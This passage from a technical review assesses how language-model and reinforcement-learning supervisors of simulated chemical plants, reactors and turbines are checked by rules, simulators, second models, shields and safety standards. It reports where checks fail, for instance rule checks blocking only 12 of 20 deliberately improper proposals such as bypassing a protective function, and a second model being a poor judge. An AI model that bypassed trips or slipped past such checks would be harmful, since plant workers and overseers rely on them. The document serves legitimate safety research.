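| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 99–398 |

Most of the reduction in plant stops came from having a system that responded at all. Vyas and Mercangöz emphasise that with checking, three of the models reduced the number of stops from 18 to between five and eight, but the same models stopped the plant in only seven scenarios with no check beyond the basic test. With one run per scenario, a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance.

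The faults may explain why the checks mattered so little for these models. A failed pump is easily handled by starting the standby pump, while seven scenarios were hard for nearly every configuration and probably account for most of the sevens in the table. That left few cases in which a check could turn a bad outcome into a good one.

Checks seem to have mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly. Checks by simulation or by rules reduced its stops from nine to five. More decisions give a model more chances to interfere, as in the stripper example. But the repeated trials also used a different diagnosis method and gave the model different feedback, so comparing the first two columns does not isolate the effect of repetition.

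Two faults show how an unchecked model could make things worse. In one, the drum that supplies liquid to the top of the column leaked. The model lowered the target for the drum's level, so the controllers drew out more liquid, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. With the simulation check, the system reduced production and the flow of liquid back to the column, so the drum did not empty before the leak ended.

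In the other, the reactor's hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity. The unchecked model cut production and changed the pressure target again and again. These changes got the plant through the fault but upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the drum ran empty after the vent was working again. The same thing happened when a second model checked the first model's actions.

The rules had their largest effect on the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. When a single pump failed, the model did nothing without the rules, but with them it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Filling in the record and reading the reasons for each rejection may have guided it towards a usable command, so the improvement may not have come from blocking dangerous actions.

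In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz submitted deliberately improper proposals, such as bypassing a protective function or venting the reactor without the required evidence. The rule checks blocked them in only 12 of 20 cases.

### Why a second language model was a poor judge

The second model made results worse in two of the five comparisons, made no difference in two and improved one by a single stop. It approved some actions that led to trips and rejected others that might have helped. Wrong rejections could also lead to trips, because the system took no new action if four proposals failed in a row, and doing nothing during a fault often results in a trip.

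One likely reason is that the judge only read about the plant. It could assess whether an explanation sounded sensible, but it could not calculate how quickly a drum would empty. It was also the same model that wrote the proposal, so it probably shared many of the same misunderstandings. In a follow-up test, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing to send more liquid to the column while the drum was draining, even in trials where they had the relevant information. Asking either model to review its own proposal would probably not have corrected this error.

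A second copy of a model is not an independent check, and it has only the information that the system sends it. People in the AutoCAMS experiments were not an independent check either, but a person can at least look at another gauge or telephone someone in the plant.

A stronger judge model from another developer, with access to a simulator, might catch errors that these small models missed. However, Misra and colleagues keep language models out of the main pass-or-fail decision and use them only to add comments. Engineers can trace a wrong verdict to a fixed rule and correct it.

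### Checking can take longer than asking a person

The average decision took between 8 and 405 seconds, depending on the model and the check. Many configurations took longer than the 20 or 30 seconds allowed for human approval in the gas-vessel example. The simulated plant paused during each decision, so a slow check carried no penalty.

In a plant that kept running, decision time could have been decisive. The plant stops about seven minutes after the pump at the top of the column fails, and confirming the fault can take two of those minutes. Mistral 7B with the simulation check averaged almost seven minutes per decision, so it would probably have been too late. GPT-5 nano with the rules took 28 seconds. Even if an operator took another 30 seconds to approve the decision, about four minutes would remain.

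Much of this delay comes from limited computing power. The three slower models ran on the researchers' own hardware, and a faster simulator would shorten the forward runs. Model fees were trivial by a plant's standards. The 100 runs in the non-repeated GPT-5 nano trials together cost $1.58.

### When no permitted action can help

Four of the hardest scenarios involved the condenser, which turns vapour from the column back into liquid. Its cooling fell to a fifth of normal, and without a response the plant stopped between 9 and 13 minutes after the first fault.

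Vyas and Mercangöz simulated each permitted response separately from the moment the system confirmed the fault. They tried starting standby pumps, changing the production rate, venting the reactor, applying emergency cooling and setting new temperature targets for the column. None kept the plant within its limits. They did not test combinations in this analysis, and one might have worked.

If no permitted action can work, it makes no difference whether the AI acts by itself or waits for approval. The best response may be to tell the operator early that it has no remedy. The operator could then send someone to restore the cooling water, or begin an orderly shutdown before the trip. An AI that keeps proposing small adjustments would leave less time for either.

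Misra and colleagues therefore count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers in their framework. If a benchmark rewarded only continued production, developers would learn to discourage all three.

### When the system already knows the fault

Some of the failures in these trials began with a wrong diagnosis. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by telling the language model what the fault was and testing only its response. One agent chose a target state for the plant, and another chose the commands to reach it. A program simulated the result, and fixed rules either approved the commands or returned them with an explanation. If no commands passed in time, the system handed control to a safety fallback.

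The trials used a small mixing unit, which moves liquid between four tanks, and a stirred-tank reactor. Each fault was simulated ten times with each model. On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The published totals, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, appear to include ten runs without a fault.) On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. A run that ended with the fallback counted as a failure even if the plant stayed safe.

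On the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never failed to switch on equipment that it needed, and all its mistakes in choosing commands involved switching on something extra. When the main pump was failing, for example, it often started that pump as well as the equipment the plan called for. The same tendency to do too much appeared in Alhazmi's quiet runs.

Explaining why an action was rejected helped only when the model was capable of proposing a better one. With the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable response in all ten runs, typically after about two rejections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs, but never after a rejection. In the other six, the check blocked bad actions but could not supply a good one. A human operator who rejects a recommendation can sometimes think of an alternative, and a plant that replaced the operator with a checking program would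 lose that ability, among other things.

The runs took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the model and the plant. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable for processes that change slowly, but not where a response is needed within milliseconds. In their tutorial, they also advise against using a language model where rules already cover the likely faults.

### What software could take over from the operator

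An operator confirming an action makes some routine checks, such as whether it is the right pump, whether the setpoint is within range, and whether someone has completed the earlier steps in the procedure. Software can make these checks in a fraction of a second and does not get tired or distracted. A person would need most of a 30-second approval to make them.

A simulation can forecast how an action will affect vessels elsewhere in the plant, which an operator cannot work out in 30 seconds. For the leaking drum, the forecast would have shown that lowering the level target, which might look reasonable on one screen, would empty the drum sooner. To catch slower problems like the drained stripper, the forecast would have to keep running after each action is approved and carried out.

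In Alhazmi's design, a single simulator produced the forecast in the language model's summary, answered its queries and checked its final proposal, so an error in the simulator could make all three wrong. The simulator matched the plant exactly in these trials, so they could not measure how often that would happen. A drifting sensor could also give the software false readings, and an operator might be the only one to notice.

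Unfamiliar faults are another gap. Vyas and colleagues point out that a simulator can test responses only to faults that engineers have already modelled. Human confirmation only partly fills this gap, because operators also struggle with unfamiliar faults. The safest response may be one that works for many causes, such as reducing production while people investigate.

The rules also depend on people's earlier decisions about which procedures apply, how much margin is enough, and whether saving production justifies a risk to equipment. Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete or incorrect plant rules can produce misleading verdicts, and they regard accountable human approval as still necessary before any real use. Their framework can reduce a system's authority when evidence is poor, but never increases it in response to a model's stated need for more.

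A plant could combine the two kinds of check. Software would reject invalid commands, simulate the rest, and show the operator the forecast with and without the proposed action. The operator would then mainly decide whether to intervene at all. In the run that drained the stripper, the screen would have shown a nearly normal pressure and a forecast in which the plant kept running without intervention. The proposed action should have been easy to refuse, and refusing it would have prevented the trip. But none of these trials included an operator, so nobody has measured how often people would refuse such a recommendation, or whether they would start to approve whatever the software had already passed.

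## Trials of learned controllers on simulated reactors and turbines

The language models in those trials relied on ordinary controllers to move the valves. A controller trained by reinforcement learning can move the valves itself every few seconds. No operator could approve each move, so operators would have to confirm a whole task instead, such as cooling a reactor at a given rate.

### How a controller learns to run a plant

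*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, by Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, considers a submarine reactor that loses a coolant pump, which can force a scram. The reactor can instead run at limited power on natural circulation, in which temperature differences keep the coolant moving without a pump. But the flow changes as the submarine tilts, and the coolant can overheat.

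The controller receives the plant's state as seven numbers: the tilt angle, and the temperature in each of the cooling loop's two legs now and at the two previous time steps. It then chooses which of eight heaters to switch on. The heaters stand in for the reactor's control rods. The reward at each step is the number of heaters switched on, minus a penalty if the temperature reaches its limit.

Training starts with random behaviour on a simulator. One neural network, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, predicts the total reward that will follow:

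G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The factor γ is between 0 and 1, so earlier rewards count for more. After each run, the program adjusts the actor towards actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. When training ends, the actor becomes the controller, and the rule it has learned is called its policy.

A penalty of this kind discourages the controller from breaking a limit but does not forbid it. Suppose running five heaters is safe and running eight is not. With a penalty of 2, running all eight earns 6 points a step and running five earns 5, so the highest-scoring policy overheats the reactor. The designer has to set the penalty high enough to prevent this.

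Some designers end a training run as soon as the plant leaves its permitted range, so the controller loses all later rewards. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) instead uses Lagrange multipliers, which adjust the weight of each limit during training. These methods influence what the controller learns, but they cannot block a bad action once the controller is running a plant.

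### From start-up to emergency cooling

Much of the early nuclear work came from Jonghyun Kim's group at Chosun University in South Korea. *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and PID Controllers* (2022) tested controllers on forming a steam bubble in the vessel that regulates a reactor's pressure, a start-up task that normally takes eight hours. The learned controllers moved three valves, one to let water out, one to add water and one to spray water into the steam.

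The group compared fully learned controllers with PID controllers, the standard industrial type, which respond to the size, duration and rate of change of an error. It tuned one set of PID controllers with a traditional rule and another with reinforcement learning. The PID controllers tuned with reinforcement learning generally reached the target fastest and with the smallest error. The fully learned controllers moved the valves less often, which reduces wear. But a PID controller has only three settings, which engineers can read and check, so in this task learning was more useful for tuning a conventional controller than for replacing it.

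The group's 2021 emergency controller lowered the temperature and pressure of a simulated reactor while keeping to a pressure-temperature curve and a cooling-rate limit. Lee (2023), in *Development of Autonomous Operation Algorithm using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the start-up and emergency work for a Westinghouse reactor. Lee reported that the controllers met their operating goals, but did not report that they were faster than a crew. In a review of the field, Gong et al. (2024) listed only one study of emergency operation, the group's own, and judged that no research had yet succeeded in handling a mixture of emergencies.

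Three Korean teams have since reported further trials in *Evaluation of Noise Robustness of DRL-Based Autonomous Aggressive Cooldown Control* (Seoung, Bae and Lee, 2025), *Preliminary Study on the Application of Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) and *Resilient Autonomous Operation for SMR Abnormal Conditions* (Kim and Kim, 2026). The last paper is from Jonghyun Kim's group, now at KAIST, another Korean university. The table compares all three with the submarine trial.

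| Trial | Simulated fault | What the controller operated | Comparator | Limit violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoung and colleagues | Small coolant leak with failed safety injection | Steam dump valves and auxiliary feedwater | Other reward designs | Cooling rate above its limit in 11 to 62 per cent of cases |
| Kim and colleagues | Extended loss of power and of the heat sink | Start of the containment spray | Another learning method | Not reported |
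| Kim and Kim | Weakened feedwater pump; ruptured heat-exchanger tube | Feedwater, steam and bypass valves; a second pump | None | Not reported |
| Montana and colleagues | Lost coolant pump | Heaters standing in for control rods | Controllers with different training | None after the initial transient with 4 K sensor errors; some with larger errors |

None of the four compared its controller with a human crew, a written procedure or a conventional controller, so none shows how much time its controller would save.

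In the coolant-leak scenario, the plant has to lose pressure quickly so that low-pressure pumps can inject water. Releasing steam cools the reactor, but cooling it by more than 55.6 °C an hour could damage the reactor vessel. Seoung and colleagues used this rate as both the target and the limit. A controller rewarded equally for cooling slightly faster or slightly slower than the target exceeded the limit in 62 per cent of cases. Reward designs meant to give no reward above the target reduced this to between 11 and 19 per cent. The most accurate controller still exceeded the limit in 17 per cent of cases.

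Rosenthal's distillation column had the same problem, a target set exactly at a limit. A lower target would leave a margin and add little time. Cooling from about 300 °C to the required 177 °C takes roughly 2.2 hours at 55.6 °C an hour, and about 15 minutes longer at 50 °C an hour. Waiting 30 seconds for approval before the cooldown begins would add less than half a per cent to the total time.

Kim and Kim trained five controllers, with a sixth setting their targets, to restore the balance between feedwater and steam without first diagnosing the fault. When the feedwater pump weakened, one controller immediately started a second pump, and the flows moved back towards normal. When a tube ruptured, another controller opened a bypass valve, and the flow began to stabilise.

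Acting without a diagnosis could help when the cause of an abnormal situation is unclear. Kim and Kim count 183 unplanned reactor trips at Korean plants since 2000, 157 of them preceded by abnormal situations. But a fixed rule could also start a second pump when flow falls, so this test does not show that learning was necessary. Kim and Kim describe the results as a qualitative proof of concept.

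The containment-spray controller made one decision every 15 minutes over 72 hours. In one set of scenarios, Kim and colleagues found by hand that the spray had to start before about 21 hours, which leaves ample time for human approval. They awarded 1 point per step, 120 for starting the spray and 200 if the containment building survived, so a successful run should earn about 600. The two learning methods finished at 87 and 75. Unless the scores were rescaled, the containment probably still failed in many runs.

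That controller also trained on a neural network that had learned to imitate a detailed accident simulator from 2,320 simulated accidents. This saves computing time, but a controller can learn to rely on the imitation's errors.

The submarine trial directly tested the effect of sensor errors. During training, a program altered the temperature readings by up to 1 K in whichever direction made the controller's choice of action least certain. This controller handled larger errors better than one trained without the altered readings, but both eventually let the coolant overheat.

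### The gas turbine trial

A combined-cycle power plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the exhaust heat to make steam for another. Hwang et al. (2026) tested three forms of control on a digital twin, a simulation matched to a real or reference plant. They checked the twin against a published US reference design and operating data from a Korean commercial plant. The tests covered a change in load, a switch of fuel and a sensor fault.

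Conventional proportional-integral control stayed within the limits but was slow and handled faults poorly. Reinforcement learning adapted better but exceeded the turbine inlet temperature limit and failed when a sensor gave false readings. The third version added supervisory agents to the learned controller that enforced limits, judged which sensors were reliable and smoothed transitions. This version changed load without exceeding limits and recovered from the sensor fault.

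Hwang et al. conclude that this version overcomes the trade-off between performance and safety. The comparison does not show that learning was responsible, because the conventional controller had none of the added agents. Giving it the same help with faulty sensors might have fixed its main weakness at much less cost. The learned controller may also have gained some of its advantage by using temperatures that the conventional controller avoided.

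The study concerns supervisory control, so it is not evidence against the fixed overspeed trip, which must act within about a second when a turbine loses its load.

### Faster decisions or a better policy

A controller can shorten an emergency by deciding sooner or by choosing actions that bring the plant back faster:

recovery time = decision delay + plant response under the chosen policy

Only the first term includes the wait for human approval, so an operator could approve a learned policy once and still gain whatever the policy saves in the second term.

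The comparisons with conventional controllers mainly concern the second term, because both kinds of controller act automatically. In the 2022 start-up trial, every controller could move the valves once every ten seconds, so the differences came from policy or tuning.

In *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor*, Lee and Kim found that a learned controller can be slower than a simple rule. The task was to raise a reactor's power to 8 per cent by diluting the boron in its coolant. A single if-then rule reached that level in 9,809 seconds, while the best learned controller took 12,837, about 50 minutes longer. The rule then overshot the target, but the learned controller stayed within one percentage point of it. The learned controller also performed better when a sensor periodically stuck. Lee and Kim acknowledge that the rule would need refinements to settle at the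 target, but they did not try any.

Learned controllers have done better in trials of routine operation. The University of Michigan's *reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) reports that they matched or beat PID controllers at following changes in electricity demand, and had lower errors when sensor readings were imperfect.

NVIDIA's *Spotlight* reports that a learned controller stabilised a simulated distillation column twice as fast as a manual operator after a large change in feed. NVIDIA, which supplied the training software, does not say how many operators or runs the comparison included. The result also does not show whether the controller reacted sooner, adjusted the column more skilfully, or both.

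None of these trials made both comparisons needed to separate the effect of the learned policy from the effect of waiting for confirmation. To measure the effect of waiting, researchers could run the same learned policy twice from the same fault, once immediately and once after a 30-second approval. To measure what the learned policy adds, they could compare the immediate run with a well-tuned conventional controller that also acts without a delay.

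### Limiting a controller that moves valves

If a supervisor can choose only among four approved procedures, engineers can simulate each one from many starting conditions before anyone uses it and remove any that are dangerous. The supervisor may still choose the wrong procedure, but engineers will already know its steps.

A controller that moves valves directly can combine small movements in far more ways. In the 2022 start-up trial, each of three valves could open further, close further or stay put, which gives 27 combinations every ten seconds. Over ten minutes there are 27⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁸⁶. A PID controller can also produce a vast number of sequences, but engineers can analyse its formula. A neural network may respond very differently to two similar readings, and engineers cannot tell from its many weights where this will happen.

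Montana and colleagues made their controller easier to inspect by training a decision tree, a set of readable if-then rules, to imitate it. The tree matched up to 97 per cent of the controller's choices. It showed that the controller would turn on all the heaters if the two legs reached very different temperatures. Such a difference could not occur in the simulated physics, so training had never penalised the choice. A tree like this can expose strange behaviour, but it cannot guarantee what the controller will do in the cases it fails to match.

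Designers can also limit the learned controller's influence. Rigby, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control*, add a learned signal to an existing PID controller. If designers also cap that signal, they limit how far a bad output can move the valve.

A shield is a program that checks each action, like those that checked the language models' proposals. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), it simulates one step ahead and rejects an action a in state s if

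max ρ(f(s, a)) > 1

where f predicts the next state and ρ is the load on each power line as a fraction of its limit. A shield can also replace a rejected action with the nearest safe one, an option in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026). For the leaking reactor, it could reduce the opening of a steam valve just enough to keep the cooling rate within its limit.

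*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an agent can score well and still be unsafe. In a toy world where agents had to avoid slipping into lava, an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and broke the rule only a few times.

Checking only one step ahead may not be enough for a plant with slow valves. If a valve needs 12 seconds to close, an action can look safe for the next second and still make a later overpressure unavoidable. A stronger shield allows only actions that leave the plant in a condition from which it can still stay within its limits. Engineers call the set of such conditions a controlled invariant set. Calculating one requires an accurate model, which is hardest to obtain for a damaged plant.

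When a learned controller has no safe action left, or its readings become unreliable, a fallback has to take over. This might be a PID controller, an approved procedure or a trip, and the handover must happen while the fallback can still work. A trip is enough for a blocked compressor, but a leaking reactor still needs active cooling after shutdown. If the reactor's fallback is a human crew, then before taking over they need to know which valves the learned controller has moved and how much water and time remain.

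## What simulated tests can prove and what safety standards require

The language-model supervisors and most of the learned controllers described so far have run only on simulated plants. Before a company puts one on real equipment, it needs to know how much of the performance came from the simulation, and it has to satisfy safety standards written mainly for fixed logic.

### Four choices that make simulated trials easier

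Vyas and Mercangöz paused their simulated acetone plant while the AI was deciding. Without an AI, the plant stopped within 15 minutes of the first fault in nine of their 20 scenarios. On a running plant, the slowest configuration could take more than half the time before the stop in each of those nine scenarios just to confirm the fault and make one decision. The plant would also keep changing during that time, so the chosen action might no longer suit its condition.

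Their software can run with the clock moving, so researchers could repeat the trials that way. Alhazmi's fixed three-minute delay is more realistic than a stopped clock, but it stayed the same however long the model took.

The second choice is what information the checking program gets. A real control room has only its instruments, which are noisy and sometimes wrong. Alhazmi's plant had 41 noisy measurements, but his forecasts started from the exact values of all 50 variables describing the plant's state and included the disturbance under way. He did this to set an upper limit on how well prediction could work. If a model fails under these conditions, poor data cannot be the cause. A success is weaker evidence because the same model might fail with ordinary instruments. In his pilot on four disturbances, Alhazmi also tried a simulator that was not given the disturbance, and the share of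 time the AI ran without handing over to an operator fell from 100 per cent to about 85 per cent.

In both trials, the same simulator served as the plant and the checker, so the checker's forecasts had no modelling error. To see what such an error could do, suppose liquid has collected in the gas vessel from the earlier timing example and reduced its gas space from 50 cubic metres to 45. The pressure would then rise from the alarm level to the trip level in 112 seconds, but a checker still using 50 cubic metres would predict 125. It would approve a response that takes 118 seconds, and the vessel would trip before the response finished.

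Vyas and Mercangöz left several real effects out of their model, including flooding. Flooding happens when liquid backs up in a distillation column. The model left it out, so no action in their trials could flood the column and no check could have warned of it. A harder test would use a detailed model as the plant and give the checker a simpler model with slightly wrong settings.

The last choice is how many times to run each test. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each scenario once, and Alhazmi ran each disturbance three times. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a few runs can easily miss a weakness. A model that mishandles a particular fault one time in five has about an even chance of passing three runs in a row (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

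### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it is needed, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call the result a 95 per cent upper bound.

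Two of Alhazmi's four language-model configurations had no trips in 39 runs, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of 7.4 per cent on the trip rate. But only 15 of those runs had a disturbance that tripped the plant under basic control. For those 15 the upper bound is 18 per cent, so the tests cannot rule out failure in almost one in five dangerous disturbances.

Even this bound assumes 15 independent trials, but there were only five disturbances, each run three times. If the three runs of a disturbance always ended the same way, there would be only five independent results, and the bound would be 45 per cent.

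Repeating a test can add very little information. Alhazmi put two conventional control systems through 64 further disturbances, three times each with different noise, and for both systems all three runs of every disturbance had the same outcome. The language models were less consistent, and each of their three trips happened in only one of that disturbance's three runs. The true bound for the language models therefore probably lies between 18 and 45 per cent.

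Full conventional control also had no trips in the 39 runs, so the same bound applies to it. The case for trusting it rests on other evidence, such as decades of use and engineers' ability to analyse its formulas.

The table compares these figures with the four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses the bands for functions needed no more than about once a year and a cost of $2.32 per run, from Alhazmi's most expensive configuration.

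| Level | Permitted probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Clean independent trials needed to reach the band | Model fees at $2.32 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 | $70 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 | $700 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 | $7,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 | $70,000 |

Showing a PFD of 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If one trial fails, showing 1 in 100 takes about 470 trials.

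A company could not collect this evidence on a real plant. If ordinary control fails once in 11 years, as in the earlier compressor example, one unit would take about 3,400 years to produce 300 emergencies. The fees for simulating them are trivial, but it is difficult to write 300 scenarios that differ in ways that matter and resemble real emergencies. Even Alhazmi's 64 extra disturbances were a synthetic spread of fault types and severities, not a sample of real emergencies.

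The bound also does not cover faults that the simulator cannot produce. If 2 per cent of real emergencies involve such faults and the AI fails in half of those emergencies, its PFD is at least 1 in 100, even after 3,000 simulated trials without a failure.

PFD is also an awkward measure for a supervisor that adjusts the plant all day, because such a supervisor can cause trouble when nothing was wrong. Failures per hour is a more useful measure. Alhazmi's 39 runs without a trip add up to 1,872 simulated hours, which puts an upper bound on the trip rate of about one in 620 hours. The lowest dangerous failure rate HSE lets anyone claim for an ordinary control system is one in 100,000 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a trip is not in itself a dangerous failure. But supporting the HSE figure would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34 years of plant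 time.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, contrasts the 94 per cent accuracy that AI developers cite with nuclear process control, where failure rates are around one in a million. The gap is smaller for less demanding functions. If every error counted as one failure on demand, a 6 per cent error rate would fall within the SIL 1 band. Someone would still have to show that the 94 per cent accuracy holds in emergencies as well as on typical questions.

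### What the standards require of a safety function

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Product developers follow it, while companies in the process industries follow IEC 61511, according to slides from the Norwegian university NTNU (2024). The main part of the IEC 61511 set sold by IEC (2026) is still the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, so its text predates current language models.

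These standards require more than testing, because tests alone can rarely prove that the failure rate is low enough. Four of the other requirements are particularly hard for AI to meet.

A safety function must be independent of the control system so that it still works when the control system fails. An AI that adjusts the plant therefore cannot also protect the plant against the AI's own mistakes. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that AI may optimise, advise and coordinate, but must have no power to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. Process safety, he writes, assumes that any person or system in control can eventually be wrong.

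An AI that is kept away from the trip can still affect safety by making the trip act more often. In the compressor example, ordinary control and the operator together failed about once in 114 years, and the overpressure reached the relief valve once in 11,400 years. If an AI system's mistakes caused one more dangerous rise in pressure every ten years, the overpressure would reach the relief valve about once in 920 years. A company that claims no safety benefit for its AI would still have to show that the AI does not make dangerous pressure rises more frequent.

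**Determinism.** Assessors need to predict what safety software will do, which is much easier if the same inputs always give the same output. Bye notes that many machine-learning programs can meet this condition to some extent, so engineers can treat them much like other deterministic software. Language models are harder to treat this way because they can invent false answers.

However, repeatable output is not enough, because a neural network may still respond very differently to two similar readings. Bye proposes limiting the AI to a few inputs and outputs, so that engineers can test it thoroughly for one purpose, and basing the safety claim on conventional back-up systems.

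**Proof testing.** A trip valve may stick months before anyone needs it. Companies therefore test the whole function at regular intervals to find such hidden failures. For a simple system, the average PFD is roughly

PFD ≈ λT/2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. A valve that fails this way once in 50 years and gets a test every year has a PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Testing it twice a year halves the figure.

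The formula works for parts that wear out or break at random, but not for an AI that misreads a certain pattern of alarms, because that error is there from the first day. More frequent tests will find it only if one of them happens to reproduce the pattern. Engineers call this a systematic failure. The standards deal with such failures by setting requirements for how a company specifies, designs, reviews and tests its software, and these requirements get stricter as the SIL rises.

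**Control of changes.** A company must analyse the effect of any change to safety software and repeat the relevant tests. Even small changes can affect how a language model responds. Alhazmi's first summary of the plant's condition gave the required and actual product grades as separate numbers. In one scenario, the model took no action in any of three runs, although the product was 13.6 percentage points off its target. When the summary also stated the gap between the two numbers, the same model with the same instructions corrected the grade in all three runs.

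Change control would therefore have to cover the prompt, the plant summary and the simulator as well as the model. Koelemij adds data sources and warns that one successful validation is not enough, because operating conditions, plant equipment and business targets change. If a supplier updates a hosted model without notice, the company may no longer be running the system it tested. Strictly, each new version would need its own 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that it fails at most 1 time in 100. The fees for these trials would be small, but people would have to review the results.

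### The standards' current position on AI

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. Engineers often cite the standard as a ban on AI.

The entry is narrower than this summary. It appears in a table of software design techniques as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it concerns AI used to correct faults. A company may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if it explains its reasons during safety planning and agrees them with the assessor. In practice this is a serious obstacle, because few assessors would accept a network whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

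The entry comes from the 2010 edition, which is still in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. IEC (2026) closed the final vote on Part 3 on 13 November 2026 but still lists it as in development.

The new edition replaces the single label "AI" with "software technology classes". These follow ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), usually known as TR 5469. Engineers can develop and assess class I technology with the existing standards. Class II needs additional methods to cover what those standards do not. For class III, no known methods are sufficient.

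A 2025 draft of the general part, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, applied the standard to class I software, and to class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The clause did not mention class III. The matching clause in the software part, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, named all three classes but left unclear how it applied to classes II and III. The final wording may differ. According to IEC (2026), the new general part clarifies how AI fits its scope but mostly refers readers to outside guidance.

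A small neural network with a few inputs might qualify as class II. A general-purpose language model would be much harder to fit into that class, because its possible inputs and outputs are practically unlimited. The BSI draft also allows SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class. A buyer could therefore wrongly assume that a computer's SIL certificate also covers the AI model running on that computer.

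TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The chemical-plant trials belong to the second group because a conventional trip could override the language model. According to the contents list from Standards Australia, the annex covers which software techniques in IEC 61508-3 apply to AI. But the certification company Nemko points out that TR 5469 contains guidance and no mandatory requirements.

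TS 22440 is meant to supply the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as covering the same three uses and working alongside the existing safety standards. Part 3 gives example applications, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on that part's committee draft, an early version, in April 2026. If the final IEC 61508 keeps the draft's wording, companies with class II software will depend on how quickly ISO and IEC finish the TS 22440 series.

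Other changes in the third edition may matter as much. The software part adds requirements for regression testing (repeating old tests after a change) and for the tools that developers use. The tool requirements could affect the simulators that train or check an AI. IEC (2026) has also revised the guidance on "proven in use" claims, which rely on a product's record in service. It would be hard to build up such a record for a language model that its supplier replaces every few months.

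### Operators face a much easier test

Supporters of autonomy can object that no operator has to complete 300 trials without a failure. Analysts routinely assign a trained operator a failure probability of one in ten, often without testing that person on that alarm. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating even that rate would take 30 drills without a failure, or 30 years at a plant that practised each emergency once a year.

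The 98 successful drills that Bridges and colleagues reported put an upper bound of 3 per cent on the failure rate. That is enough to support a failure rate of one in ten, but not the one in a hundred that HSE considers possible with exceptional care. The draft of IEC 61508 allows a person to be part of a safety system but does not cover the related human-factors requirements in detail.

This objection is strong where the AI would do only what an operator does now. If thin evidence is enough to accept a claim that a person will fail one time in ten, it seems inconsistent to demand far more evidence for the same claim about an AI. Thirty varied, realistic trials without a failure would give the AI a better record than many operators have.

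However, two differences favour the operator. If 100 plants use the same model, a pattern of alarms that misleads it at one plant will probably mislead it at all of them, while operators vary in training and experience. An operator can also look for evidence outside the control system. These are good reasons to limit the credit given to an AI, but not to give it none.

When an operator confirms the AI's actions, a company also cannot multiply their separate failure rates, because the operator is not an independent check. If each failed independently one time in ten, both would fail together one time in 100. But if the AI fails one time in ten and the operator misses 43 per cent of those failures, the rate in the AutoCAMS experiment, the combined failure rate is about one in 23.

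Directly comparing human operators with AI would be more informative than either argument. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that researchers could run both through the same scenarios on their simulator, provided each had the same information and time. Neither they nor Alhazmi made this comparison.

### A staged route to real equipment

A company could gather evidence in five stages, increasing what the AI can affect only when the earlier results support it.

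**Offline replay** feeds the AI recordings of the plant's past operation. These include instrument failures, data gaps and maintenance work that a simulator usually leaves out. Most of the recordings will be of normal operation, so replay is an easy way to test whether the AI proposes actions when none are needed. An AI that checks the plant every two hours makes 4,380 decisions a year. If it wrongly proposes an action in 1 per cent of them, operators would get about 44 unnecessary requests a year.

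Replaying a recorded incident cannot show whether a different action would have worked, because the recording only covers how the plant responded to what the operators did. The results may also look too good if the model has had access to a published report on the incident.

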